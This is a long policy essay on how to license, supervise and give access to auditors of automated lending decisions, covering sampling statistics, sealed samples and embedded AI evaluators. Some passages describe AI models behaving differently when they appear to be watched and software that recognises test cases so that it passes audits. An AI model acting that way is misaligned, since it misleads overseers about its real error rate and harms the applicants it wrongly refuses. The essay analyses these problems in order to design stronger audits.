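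The licence should also be limited to particular kinds of work. Someone who can test an AI tutor in a classroom may know nothing about irregular income. Kalkar and colleagues suggest also certifying individual evaluators and testing their skills from time to time, as forensic laboratories do. The best tests are hidden in ordinary work, since people tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested.

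The designation body could test an auditor by including, among the lender's files, real refusals that an expert panel had already judged, without telling the auditor which ones they were. The test would show whether the auditor misses errors, and whether it misses more when the lender is a valuable client. The refusals would need to be real because an invented one wouldn't match the lender's chain of hashes, and an attentive auditor would notice.

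Inspections matter only if the designation body is willing to revoke a designation. GovBuddy's text of SB 813 lists the grounds that California's agency must consider, including misleading statements in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. Under AB 1405, members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors can't punish employees for protected whistleblowing, which matters because a junior analyst may be the only person who knows that the auditor never reviewed the files.

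For accountants who meet certain conditions, AB 1405 waives some of its reporting and independence rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids some duplication, because accountants already have professional rules. But two auditors doing the same job for the same lender could answer to different bodies, and the accountancy board may not know much about credit models. The two bodies should at least use the same test files and publish the results in the same form.

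In a small market, it is also harder for the supervisor to remove a bad auditor. If only four firms can audit credit models, striking one off leaves a quarter of the work undone, and the designation body will be tempted to issue another warning instead. This is another reason to spend part of a common fund on new entrants.

The designation body can also come to serve the firms it supervises, for example if it depends on their fees. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency expected an earlier version of the registry to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. If 100 auditors had to cover that through registration fees, each would pay between $50,000 and $100,000 a year. Small firms would leave, and the agency would depend on fees from a few large ones that it could hardly afford to lose. Funding the registry through a levy on operators or the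 general budget would make it easier to remove an auditor.

Companies can also gain influence through their expertise. SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The agency may consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate", but the bill doesn't guarantee them a place. The people who know most about the systems should take part, but someone who represents refused applicants should have a permanent seat too.

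Politics can distort supervision as well. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a body outside government might be safer from changes of administration, budget cuts and public-sector salary limits. They point to ABET, a nonprofit that has long accredited American engineering degrees. But a private body can be just as dependent on the industry that pays its fees, and voters can't remove its directors. Whichever form a legislature chooses, the body shouldn't carry out audits itself, because it would be judging its own work.

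The inspectors' work needs checking too. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who re-checked audits in Gujarat might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. Each year, a state auditor could re-examine a random sample of the audits that the inspectors had accepted, much as the New York State Comptroller repeated New York City's reviews of hiring audits. The state auditor could then publish both sets of results.

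## What auditors may see and publish

An honest auditor with a secure fee will still miss the translator's second bank account if the lender provides only a table of refusal rates. An audit regime must therefore specify how much of the system each outsider may examine and what they may make public.

### What each level of access can establish

| What the auditor sees | What this can establish | What it leaves open |
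|---|---|---|
| Outcome statistics | Whether the lender refuses some groups more often | Whether any refusal was wrong |
| Individual records | Whether each refusal follows from the recorded facts and the declared rules | Whether the recorded facts are true |
| The running system | How the system responds to applications the auditor makes up | How often such applications arrive in practice |
| Code, training data and staff | Why the system makes a particular mistake | How many applicants the mistake affected |

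Suppose 50,000 people apply to the lender in a year, 8,000 of them with irregular earnings. The lender refuses 4,000 of those 8,000 (50%) and 16,000 of the other 42,000 (38%). The gap justifies a closer look, but it may exist only because irregular earners fail the declared rules more often.

An auditor with individual records can judge each refusal. The translator's refusal looks wrong only when the auditor compares the recorded income with the tax authority's figure.

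With access to the running system, the auditor could submit the translator's application twice, once with one bank account and once with both. If the system approved only the second, the auditor would have located the fault. But the lender might give the auditor a better version of the software than the one it uses on the public. The auditor can guard against this by checking the version's digest and rerunning old applications to see whether they produce the recorded results.

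According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported in August 2026 that language models behaved differently depending on whom they seemed to be talking to. They tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously, though the effects were small on average.

*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) treats black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs, as the minimum for auditing a model. White-box access adds the code and the model's parameters, and "outside-the-box" access adds context such as the training data. Diakopoulos would choose the level of access to suit the audit's question. To check the lender's 5% error limit, auditors need individual records more than black-box access, because the limit concerns real applicants.

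Auditors also need someone to explain the documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. An engineer might explain in ten minutes why the software reads only one account.

### Who needs which level?

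Regulators need every level of access, and the power to compel it, because they may have to fine the lender or stop it using the system. They rarely have enough staff to use it all, so licensed auditors do much of the detailed work. An auditor needs individual records, outside facts to compare them with, a test copy of the system and interviews with staff, but only for the system and period under audit.

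Vetted researchers, whom a public body has approved for a particular project, can look for problems outside any one auditor's assignment. With records from ten lenders, a researcher might find that the same income-reading software works poorly for freelancers at all of them. Researchers need records with the names removed for this work, but they seldom need access to the running system.

Journalists and civil society groups shouldn't ordinarily see strangers' loan files. They need published statistics and audit reports, and they can gather their own evidence from test applications or from records that refused applicants donate. Suppose a consumer group collects donated records of 200 refusals and shows that 60 were wrong. The group can't conclude that 30% of all the lender's refusals are wrong, because people who feel cheated are more likely to donate their records.

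The person affected needs the least data and may find a mistake fastest. If the refusal letter gave the $28,000 figure, the translator would see at once that an account was missing. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. Data protection law goes further in some cases. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. But the translator can't tell from their own file whether the lender makes the same mistake with other freelancers.

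### How a licensed auditor would get access

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the auditor file a plan before testing begins. The plan lists what evidence the auditor needs, and where and for how long the auditor will use it. Any later change needs a recorded reason, and the final report separates the planned tests from exploratory ones. Otherwise an auditor could try fifty comparisons and present the worst result as if it came from the only test planned.

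The designation body then checks that the request is proportionate to the question and the risk. It would probably approve a plan to test the error limit with 400 complete files, but probably not a plan to copy all 20,000. The body or its contractor also checks the auditor's staff, premises and computers. Auditors sign enforceable confidentiality agreements and read sensitive material in a controlled environment that restricts copying.

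If the lender objects to a request, it has to propose an alternative. For example, it might decline to hand over the source code of its income-reading software but offer to run any test applications the auditor writes. If the two can't agree, an arbitration authority makes a final and binding decision. Kalkar and colleagues set no deadline for that decision, which is a weakness because a lender could delay the auditor's access for months even if it lost the dispute.

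Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist or a supplier won't release it. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, relied on an outside developer and failed to give the state auditor complete data. Kalkar and colleagues would let the auditor report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. Suppose 40 of the lender's 400 sampled files lack bank transactions, and the auditor finds nine wrong refusals among the other 360. The lender passes with 11 or fewer errors, but the true total could be anywhere from 9 to 49, so the auditor can't tell whether it should pass. If the auditor dropped the 40 files, the lender would pass with an error rate of 2.5%, and it would have an incentive to withhold its worst files.

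The proposal is meant to stop companies from gaming audits by withholding information. It will work only if an operator gains nothing from a finding of "insufficient evidence". A lender likely to fail its audit would much prefer that finding, unless the regime does not count it as a pass.

### Researchers' access to large platforms

Kalkar and colleagues borrow parts of this procedure from Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers the same large platforms and search engines as the Act's audit requirement. A researcher who wants a platform's non-public data applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. They must also show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and commit to publishing the results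 free of charge. The coordinator in the country where the platform is based then requests the data, so the platform has to answer an authority that can fine it.

The platform has 15 days to object, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would create significant risks to its security or to confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative, and the coordinator decides within another 15 days. Having the coordinator rule on objections to its own request is quick, though platforms would probably trust a separate arbiter more. The research must also concern "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content. A similar law for lenders would therefore help researchers find patterns but wouldn't replace audits of individual refusals.

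The Act dates from 2022, but researchers couldn't apply for non-public data until October 29, 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. The rules give the coordinator up to 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to decide on an application. The lender would refuse about 6,150 more people in that time.

The route for non-public data has a short record, so the best evidence comes from an older part of Article 40, which covers data that is already public. Platforms resisted giving researchers even public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that burdensome procedures at Meta and TikTok often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. That investigation had taken two years, and many research grants would have run out in that time. A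 lending regime that copied Article 40 would need to impose penalties much faster.

### What authorities can demand under the AI Act

The EU AI Act gives public authorities access to high-risk systems, but gives no similar right to independent auditors or researchers. Under Article 74, a market surveillance authority gets full access to a system's documentation and to the data its provider used to train and test it. For a regulated lender, this authority is normally the financial supervisor. The authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. Article 21 lets authorities request the logs a system generates automatically.

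As adopted in 2024, Article 77 of the EU AI Act lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, obtain any documentation created under the Act that they need for their work. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a system has discriminated, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that they request documents through that authority too. This would spare companies duplicate requests, but equality regulators could no longer request the documents from companies directly.

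On paper, these powers give more access to a system than researchers have under Article 40. But they are useful only if an authority exercises them, and New York's complaint-driven enforcement of its hiring law suggests that one may not. Postponing the Act's high-risk duties also delays most of the documents.

### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Lenders have good reasons to protect some information. A rival with the model's parameters could copy it, and applicants who knew exactly which spending patterns it penalises might disguise theirs. Having the auditor inspect the model in a controlled room, without taking a copy, addresses the first risk, and limiting what the auditor publishes addresses the second. But the lender shouldn't make the final decision on what counts as secret. In the phone-contract case, the Court of Justice required a company that claims a trade secret to show the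 information to the regulator or court, which then weighs secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. An arbiter could do the same in an audit.

The security objection also has merit, because attackers target auditors. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but treats both incidents as near-misses. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), and limits details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved.

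Such rules reduce leaks, but keeping the data in one secure room protects better against theft. The custodian that stores the lender's encrypted records should run the room, because a lender running it could see which files the auditor opened.

Privacy is the hardest of the three objections to answer, because refused applicants never agreed to let an auditor read their bank statements. The proportionality check reduces the number of people whose files are exposed from 20,000 to 400. Removing names gives limited further protection, since payments from three publishers and rent in a small town could identify the translator. Researchers should therefore also work in the secure room and take out only totals, with very small groups merged. These measures don't stop an authorised auditor from repeating what it has read. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an auditor that does so should lose its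 licence and face further legal penalties.

### Who gets to read the findings?

Kalkar and colleagues would give the company a defined period to correct faults or dispute findings, and would keep unresolved disputes visible in the record. The lender and the designation body would get the full report. A regulator or court would also get it if the lender had to correct something. An arbiter would see the parts relevant to a dispute. The supplier of the income-reading software would learn how its product performed without seeing the lender's confidential information. Standards bodies and policymakers would receive anonymous results from many audits, and the public would get a statement of what the auditor examined, the overall result and its limitations.

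This protects secrets well, but the public statement could contain very little information. An applicant learns much less from "failed" than from "22 of 400 refusals were wrong, 16 of them involving irregular earnings". Those counts reveal nothing about how the model works, so a regime can safely require auditors to publish them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two leading AI developers gave outside evaluators access on terms that the public can compare. These arrangements concern the safety of AI models and do not directly cover whether a lender or employer decided correctly, but they show how companies negotiate an evaluator's independence.

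In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. By mid-October, a METR team had begun work with access that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes the company's terms and describes six researchers with company laptops, office space and internal tools. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, set out their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

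| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Four months, limited to agreed questions | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
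| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI must attest to what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can disclose | Whether it considers a redaction justified | How redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

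OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee level" access Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its own access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot as a voluntary step but also concludes that it falls short of the promise. He compares the role of the fourth organisation, Goodfire, to contract work because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings.

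Anthropic's terms look better, but its right to redact limited what the first results could include. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and estimated that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review. This right is much broader than the narrow categories in the October announcement, perhaps because the work began under earlier terms.

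METR could still publish a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The right to report protected METR's conclusions, but readers had to take much of the evidence on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that safety standards can't develop on the basis of opaque judgement, and that AI companies don't yet make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. A lender's auditor has an easier task, because the regime has already declared the error limit and the auditor only has to publish an error count and explain how it judged the files.

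An auditor should at least disclose whether missing evidence matters to the audit's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four AI companies, states at the start that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Every audit under a lending regime could include a similar statement.

OpenAI's attestation rule is harder to defend. If one of the lender's engineers told the auditor that managers knew the software missed second accounts, the auditor couldn't report the remark under this rule unless the lender confirmed it or the auditor found other proof. Apollo can at least announce that OpenAI declined to attest. An employee's casual remark can be mistaken, so checking it before publication is sensible, but a better rule would let the auditor publish the claim as unconfirmed, with the company's reply.

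Transluce's full findings, including those about internal models, go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is more independent than the managers who run the models, but it is still part of the organisation under review. The unredacted report on a lender should go to the designation body.

OpenAI can also request a delay before publication, which is reasonable if a report describes a security hole that the company needs time to close. A regime should cap the delay and limit it to that purpose, because the lender would refuse about 1,670 more applications in each extra month, about 93 of them wrongly.

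Chiodo worries that working inside a company, where auditors have a desk and go to staff drinks, will also make it difficult for them to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the setup was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The lender's auditor has to interview employees, but it can do so without being based in the lender's offices.

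### Access without control

Neither METR at Anthropic nor Transluce at OpenAI takes payment from the company, although both use computing resources that the company provides. Not being paid removes one source of pressure, but the company still decides whether to let them back in. Transluce hopes to follow its pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 but has yet to agree the details with OpenAI, so it will probably be writing about the company while negotiating with it for deeper access.

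*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., November 2026) suggests that access of this kind can leave evaluators dependent. It studies 12 African AI evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In one joint test, Kenyan staff wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institutes ran the tasks and scored them within their own framework. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan team could probably have spotted errors in Kiswahili, but it didn't control the scoring tools.

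Only two of the 12 projects gave the African team control of both the design and the resources, and only those two reached high independence. Teams that controlled only the design never got beyond partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that part of this result follows from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat tests, and that 12 cases are too few for statistics. Money doesn't fully explain the pattern. Canada, a rich country, also had no documented role in running the models, and African hospitals only supplied scans for one medical study even though it needed only a single consumer graphics card.

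OpenAI's plans for METR fall somewhere in between. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR sets its own priorities, but only within a single training run that OpenAI has agreed to open. A lender could similarly open every file on salaried applicants and none on freelancers. Its auditor should be able to choose which groups of refusals to examine, write its own test applications and run them on the custodian's copy of the system. That access should last for the auditor's full term of two or three years, so that the lender can't end it after a harsh first report.

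## Drawing the sample and judging the decisions

Even with full access, an auditor can't study all 20,000 refusals, and the choice of which ones to judge can decide the result. US food aid (SNAP) is a well-documented example. States decide who qualifies, check a random sample of their own decisions and report the error rate to the federal government, which for years paid bonuses for low rates. According to the Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*, Virginia's agency admitted hiring a consultant who trained its checkers to find decisions correct by "whatever means necessary". If they couldn't, they had to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. Checkers who objected said their manager threatened to fire them. The agency collected bonuses for three years.

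Virginia wasn't unusual. Tennessee's settlement over the same consultant's advice was the ninth, according to the Department of Justice. Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA* reports that an internal federal review found biased practices at 42 of 53 agencies. Federal staff re-check part of each state's sample, but only cases the state has completed, so they can miss errors in the cases it dropped. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* (2015) concluded that the process understated the error rate. Lieb's *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026) explains that from October 2027 a state's share of the cost of food aid will depend on its error rate, so the temptation to understate errors will probably grow.

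### What 181 files can show

The invented lender's regime requires fewer than 5% of its refusals to be wrong. Suppose the declaring authority accepts at most a 5% chance of passing a lender whose true rate is exactly 5%. This is looser than the 2.5% in the lender's original claim, so the auditor needs fewer than 400 files. deVadoss uses the exact binomial test, which starts from the chance that a random sample of *n* files contains exactly *k* wrong refusals when the true rate is *p*:

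P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*<sup>k</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>n−k</sup>

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* files out of *n*. For 181 files and a true rate of 5%, the formula gives:

| Wrong refusals in the sample | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 0.42% |
| 3 | 1.32% |
| 4 | 3.08% |
| 4 or fewer | 4.92% |

The lender therefore passes with four errors or fewer. Allowing a fifth would raise the risk to 10.7%. With 180 files, the risk at four errors would be 5.07%, so 181 is the smallest sample that allows four errors. The number of refusals hardly affects the sample size, so a lender that issued two million would also need 181 files.

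A sample of 59 files would be enough if the auditor allowed no errors, but lenders that comply could easily fail. If 2% of a lender's refusals were wrong, it would pass the 59-file audit 30% of the time, the 181-file audit 70% of the time and the 400-file audit 89% of the time. So a larger sample mostly protects lenders that comply, and a failed audit doesn't prove that a lender is over the limit. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, find that states' food-aid bills will also vary considerably from year to year by chance alone.

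Repeated audits favour bad lenders instead. A lender at exactly 5% that took a new 181-file audit after every failure would have a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. deVadoss simulated sequences of 24 audits in which about 30% of the systems were exactly at the limit. When every audit used the same test, at least one of these systems passed in 23% of the sequences. Halving the permitted risk after each audit cut this to 1%, but it also cut the share of acceptable systems that passed from 94% to 21%. A lender that passes should at least have to publish how many attempts it took.

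### How to pass by knowing the sample

Suppose that 8% of the refusals are wrong, which affects 1,600 people a year. An honestly drawn sample of 181 would contain about 14 errors on average and would pass about once in a thousand audits (0.09%).

If the lender knows which files the auditor will check, it can have a loan officer review those applications before refusing them. Suppose this prevents four in five errors. The error rate in the sample falls to 8% × (1 − 0.8) = 1.6%, and the lender passes the audit 83% of the time. The reviews prevent about 12 wrongful refusals, but the lender still wrongly refuses nearly 1,590 people.

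Software could make fewer errors on test cases than on real ones without anyone planning it, if the two look different. In deVadoss's model, a system with true error rate *p* recognises a test case with probability *d* and then avoids a share *ε* of its errors, so the audit measures an error rate of *p*(1 − *dε*). If *p* is 6%, *ε* is 60% and the audit covers 400 files, a system that recognises every test case would pass 74% of the time. The pass rate would fall to 9% if it recognised half of them and to 0.2% if it recognised none.

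### Sealing the sample

deVadoss's remedy is a sealed sample of real decisions, chosen in advance and kept secret until the lender has made them. For the lender, it would work like this:

1. Before the year begins, the auditor picks 181 numbers at random between 1 and 20,000.
2. The auditor hashes the list together with a long random secret and publishes the hash. This commitment hides the list but stops the auditor from changing it later.
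3. The lender decides applications as usual and numbers its refusals in order.
4. Adjudicators judge the refusals whose numbers are on the list.
5. The auditor publishes the list and the secret, and anyone can check them against the hash.

The sample is unbiased because the lender can't treat the chosen refusals differently. Let *x*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if refusal *i* is wrong and 0 if it is right. Every refusal has the same 181-in-20,000 chance of being on the list, whatever its *x*<sub>i</sub>, so the expected number of errors in the sample is

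(181 ÷ 20,000) × (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *x*<sub>20,000</sub>) = (181 ÷ 20,000) × 1,600 = 14.48

Dividing by 181 gives 8%, the true rate. This holds even if the errors all fell in one bad week.

The argument assumes that the list of sampled numbers stays secret, including while the cases are judged. If the auditor asked the lender for refusal 3,400 in March, the lender would learn one of the numbers, so the auditor should get the files from the custodian that stores the encrypted copies. The argument also assumes that adjudicators can tell afterwards whether a refusal was wrong, that the lender does not control them, and that the numbered list of refusals is complete. The federal food-aid rules in the eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling* require a full list of refusals and forbid substituting one sampled case for another.

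Those rules generally recommend taking every *k*th case after a random start. That is simple, but a lender that discovered one chosen number could work out the rest. The year might also end after only 18,000 refusals, leaving about 18 of the chosen numbers unused. The auditor can prevent both problems by committing to a random order of all 20,000 numbers and taking the first 181 that match actual refusals.

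The random numbers used to draw the sample have to come from a proper random source, not an AI model. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), researchers told AI agents to send about 1% of customer requests to human review at random. When the requests had no identification numbers, four models selected none of 384. When the requests had identification numbers, the models selected one in 78 of 2,304 answers, and every choice followed a pattern in the number, such as being a multiple of 100.

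### Drawing the sample after the records are fixed

An auditor who holds a secret list might sell it. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) avoids this by ensuring that nobody knows the sample until the records are fixed. The lender would hash each record and register the list of hashes with several independent servers. Seconds later, a public network whose members jointly produce random numbers would publish a new one, and a fixed formula would use it to select 181 records. Anyone could repeat the calculation.

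The lender could still register the same list in many different orders, getting a new draw each time, and show the auditor only the most favorable one. With 1,000 records, ten of them bad, and a 10% sample, a single draw misses all the bad records 35% of the time, but at least one of five draws misses them all 88% of the time. Karamuk and colleagues therefore tie each audit to a name agreed in advance, and an honest server refuses a second list under that name. This works only if at least one of the required servers is honest.

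If the lender fails to produce a sampled record, that decision counts as a failure. The eCFR's food-aid rules for reviewing refusals are more lenient about missing records. Under those rules, a refusal is invalid if the reviewer can't verify it, but if the whole case record is missing, the review is classed as "not completed". A lending regime should count the refusal as wrong in both cases.

For the lender, this method seems better than a secret list because the lender's log already gets a fixed hash every night. But neither method finds refusals that the lender never recorded, so the auditor still has to compare the log with the credit bureau's list of queries.

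### A low average can hide a group

Suppose instead that 10% of refusals go to people with irregular earnings and 20% of those are wrong, while only 1% of the rest are. The overall rate is

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%

The lender is within its limit, although it wrongly refuses 400 of 2,000 irregular earners. A random sample of 181 files would contain only about 18 from this group. Even if all 18 refusals were correct, that would prove little, because a group with a 5% error rate would produce 18 correct refusals 40% of the time.

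The auditor would need to sample about 1,810 files in proportion from all refusals to get 181 from the group, and half of such samples would still contain too few. Sampling the group directly takes 181 files. If each file costs $50 to judge, direct sampling costs $9,050 instead of $90,500. If 20% of the group's refusals were wrong, the group would have less than one chance in a trillion of passing the four-error test.

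The auditor then has to weight the results. If 36 of 181 irregular earners' files and 2 of 181 other files are wrong, pooling the files gives an error rate of 10.5%. Weighting the two groups' error rates by each group's share of refusals gives 3.0%.

Sampling in proportion requires more files as the group gets smaller. For a group that makes up 1% of decisions, deVadoss calculates a total of 31,200 files, which is more than the lender's refusals for the year. The total is that high because the calculation also requires an acceptable group to pass 80% of the time. Testing more groups also creates more chances for error. If exactly 5% of the decisions in each of ten groups were wrong, at least one group would pass 40% of the time. The declaring authority should therefore name the groups before the audit and demand stronger evidence for each when there are many. Someone other than the lender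 should decide who belongs to each group.

### Who judges the refusals?

If the lender's own staff judge the sample, they can reduce the error count from 14 to four by excusing ten errors. The panel that the declaring authority appoints should therefore not depend on the lender for its pay or future work. It should not depend on the auditor either, if its judgements will be used to assess the auditor.

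The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) is a good example of outsiders judging refusals. Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans, mainly for older Americans, and often require doctors to get approval before treatment. The inspectors randomly sampled 250 refusals from 15 large insurers in one week of June 2019, and 247 were eligible. Coding experts compared each with Medicare's rules, and doctors reviewed those that depended on medical need. The inspectors estimated that 13% of the refusals were for treatment that met Medicare's rules. Only 3% of the refusals were mistakes that the insurers reversed within three months, so counting successful appeals would have missed most of the mistakes.

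A few insurers found and corrected errors while preparing the files the inspectors had requested. The inspectors didn't credit these corrections to the insurers' normal process. The lender's panel should likewise judge the refusal as the lender first made it.

In the medical reviews, three doctors discussed the case if the first doctor thought the treatment was necessary, but if the first doctor thought it unnecessary, the refusal stood unless that doctor wanted a second opinion. Mistakes in the insurers' favour were therefore less likely to be found.

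Having two adjudicators judge every file separately would avoid this. They shouldn't know each other's answers, the lender's name or how many errors the panel has already found, since someone who knows it has found four may hesitate to report a fifth. The panel could also mix in approved applications and ask "should this person get the loan?", so that the adjudicators don't start from the lender's answer. Under the eCFR's *Performance Reporting System*, food-aid reviewers must withdraw from a case if they took part in the decision, discussed it with those who did or know the people involved.

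Even honest mistakes by adjudicators can greatly affect the result. Suppose 2% of the lender's refusals are wrong, and a single adjudicator catches all of them but also marks 3% of the correct refusals as wrong. The measured error rate rises to about 4.9%, and the lender's chance of passing drops from 70% to about 5%. If two such adjudicators judge every file and a third settles their disagreements, the chance recovers to about 61%, provided their mistakes are unrelated.

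The third adjudicator shouldn't see the earlier answers. The auditor should publish how often the first two adjudicators disagreed and whether the result depends on those disagreements. If they agree that three refusals are wrong and disagree about four, the number of wrong refusals is between three and seven, and whether the lender passes depends entirely on the disputed files. In the food-aid system, a state that disputes a federal re-check has 20 days to appeal to an arbitrator who took no part in the re-check. A similar appeal for the lender would be fair if someone representing refused applicants could use it too.

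Sometimes the disagreement comes from unclear rules. The Medicare inspectors couldn't tell whether the government would allow some of the refusals, because its guidance didn't specify when an insurer's own criteria were too restrictive. Adjudicators need a way to record that the rules don't settle a case, and the declaring authority should then clarify them for future decisions.

They should also record separately whether the refusal was right and whether the stated reason was. If the translator whose income was misread also had too much debt, the refusal would be correct but the reason in the letter would be false. A single error rate can hide this difference. The Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives a 44.5% error rate for refused, stopped and suspended food aid in fiscal 2023, but the decision itself was inaccurate in only 17% of cases. Many of the other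 errors concerned notices, procedures or timing.

### Scoring the auditor with the same files

The panel's judgements can also show whether the auditor is any good. Before seeing them, the auditor states an estimate *r* of the lender's error rate, perhaps from testing the running system. As with the declared mix of cases, the designation body uses the quadratic score, here the squared difference between *r* and 1 for a wrong refusal or 0 for a correct one. If the true rate is *p*, deVadoss shows that the average score is

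*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

Reporting the true rate again gives the best (lowest) expected score. If that rate is 8%, an auditor who reports 8% can expect a score of 0.0736, and one who reports 1.6% can expect 0.0777. Over 181 files, the accurate auditor would score better about 96% of the time, even though the gap in expected scores is small.

Smaller mistakes are harder to detect. If the true rate is 6%, an auditor who says 5% will score better than one who says 6% about 35% of the time. The designation body should therefore combine scores from many audits before it rewards or removes any auditor. The score is also only as reliable as the panel's judgments, and if the panel is lenient, an auditor would learn to predict its lenient answers.

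### When nobody knows the right answer

An adjudicator with the tax authority's figures can tell whether the translator earned $30,000. But if the declared rule were to refuse only people unlikely to repay, no document could show whether a refusal was right, because the translator would have had no loan to repay. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes like this, which never come into being, from outcomes that exist but are hidden, as the translator's income is from the lender.

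*Hidden Tails* (2026) shows the scale of the problem with data from LendingClub, an American online lender. The company rejected 337,277 of 390,644 applications from 2012, and 8,644 of the 53,367 loans it issued ended in default. If it had lent to everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2.2%, if every rejected applicant had repaid, to 88.6%, if none had. The data alone can't narrow that range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only by assuming, among other things, that the recorded facts account for who was selected, which is doubtful if a loan officer noticed something that isn't in the file.

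*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that testing a lending model only on people who got loans systematically misstates its accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

When nobody can observe an outcome, experts can estimate it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients after cardiac arrest, including some whose chances of recovery nobody can check. It uses standard measures where the outcome is certain and doctors' estimates where it isn't. A lender's auditor could do the same, but should report the two results separately, because the loan officers making the estimates may share the model's biases about freelancers.

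The lender could get more direct evidence by lending to 200 people chosen at random from those the model would have refused. If 150 repaid, between about 68% and 81% of all such people would probably repay on the same terms. But the lender would bear the losses, and loans that people can't afford harm the borrowers too. Small loans would limit the damage but give less evidence about whether people would repay large ones.

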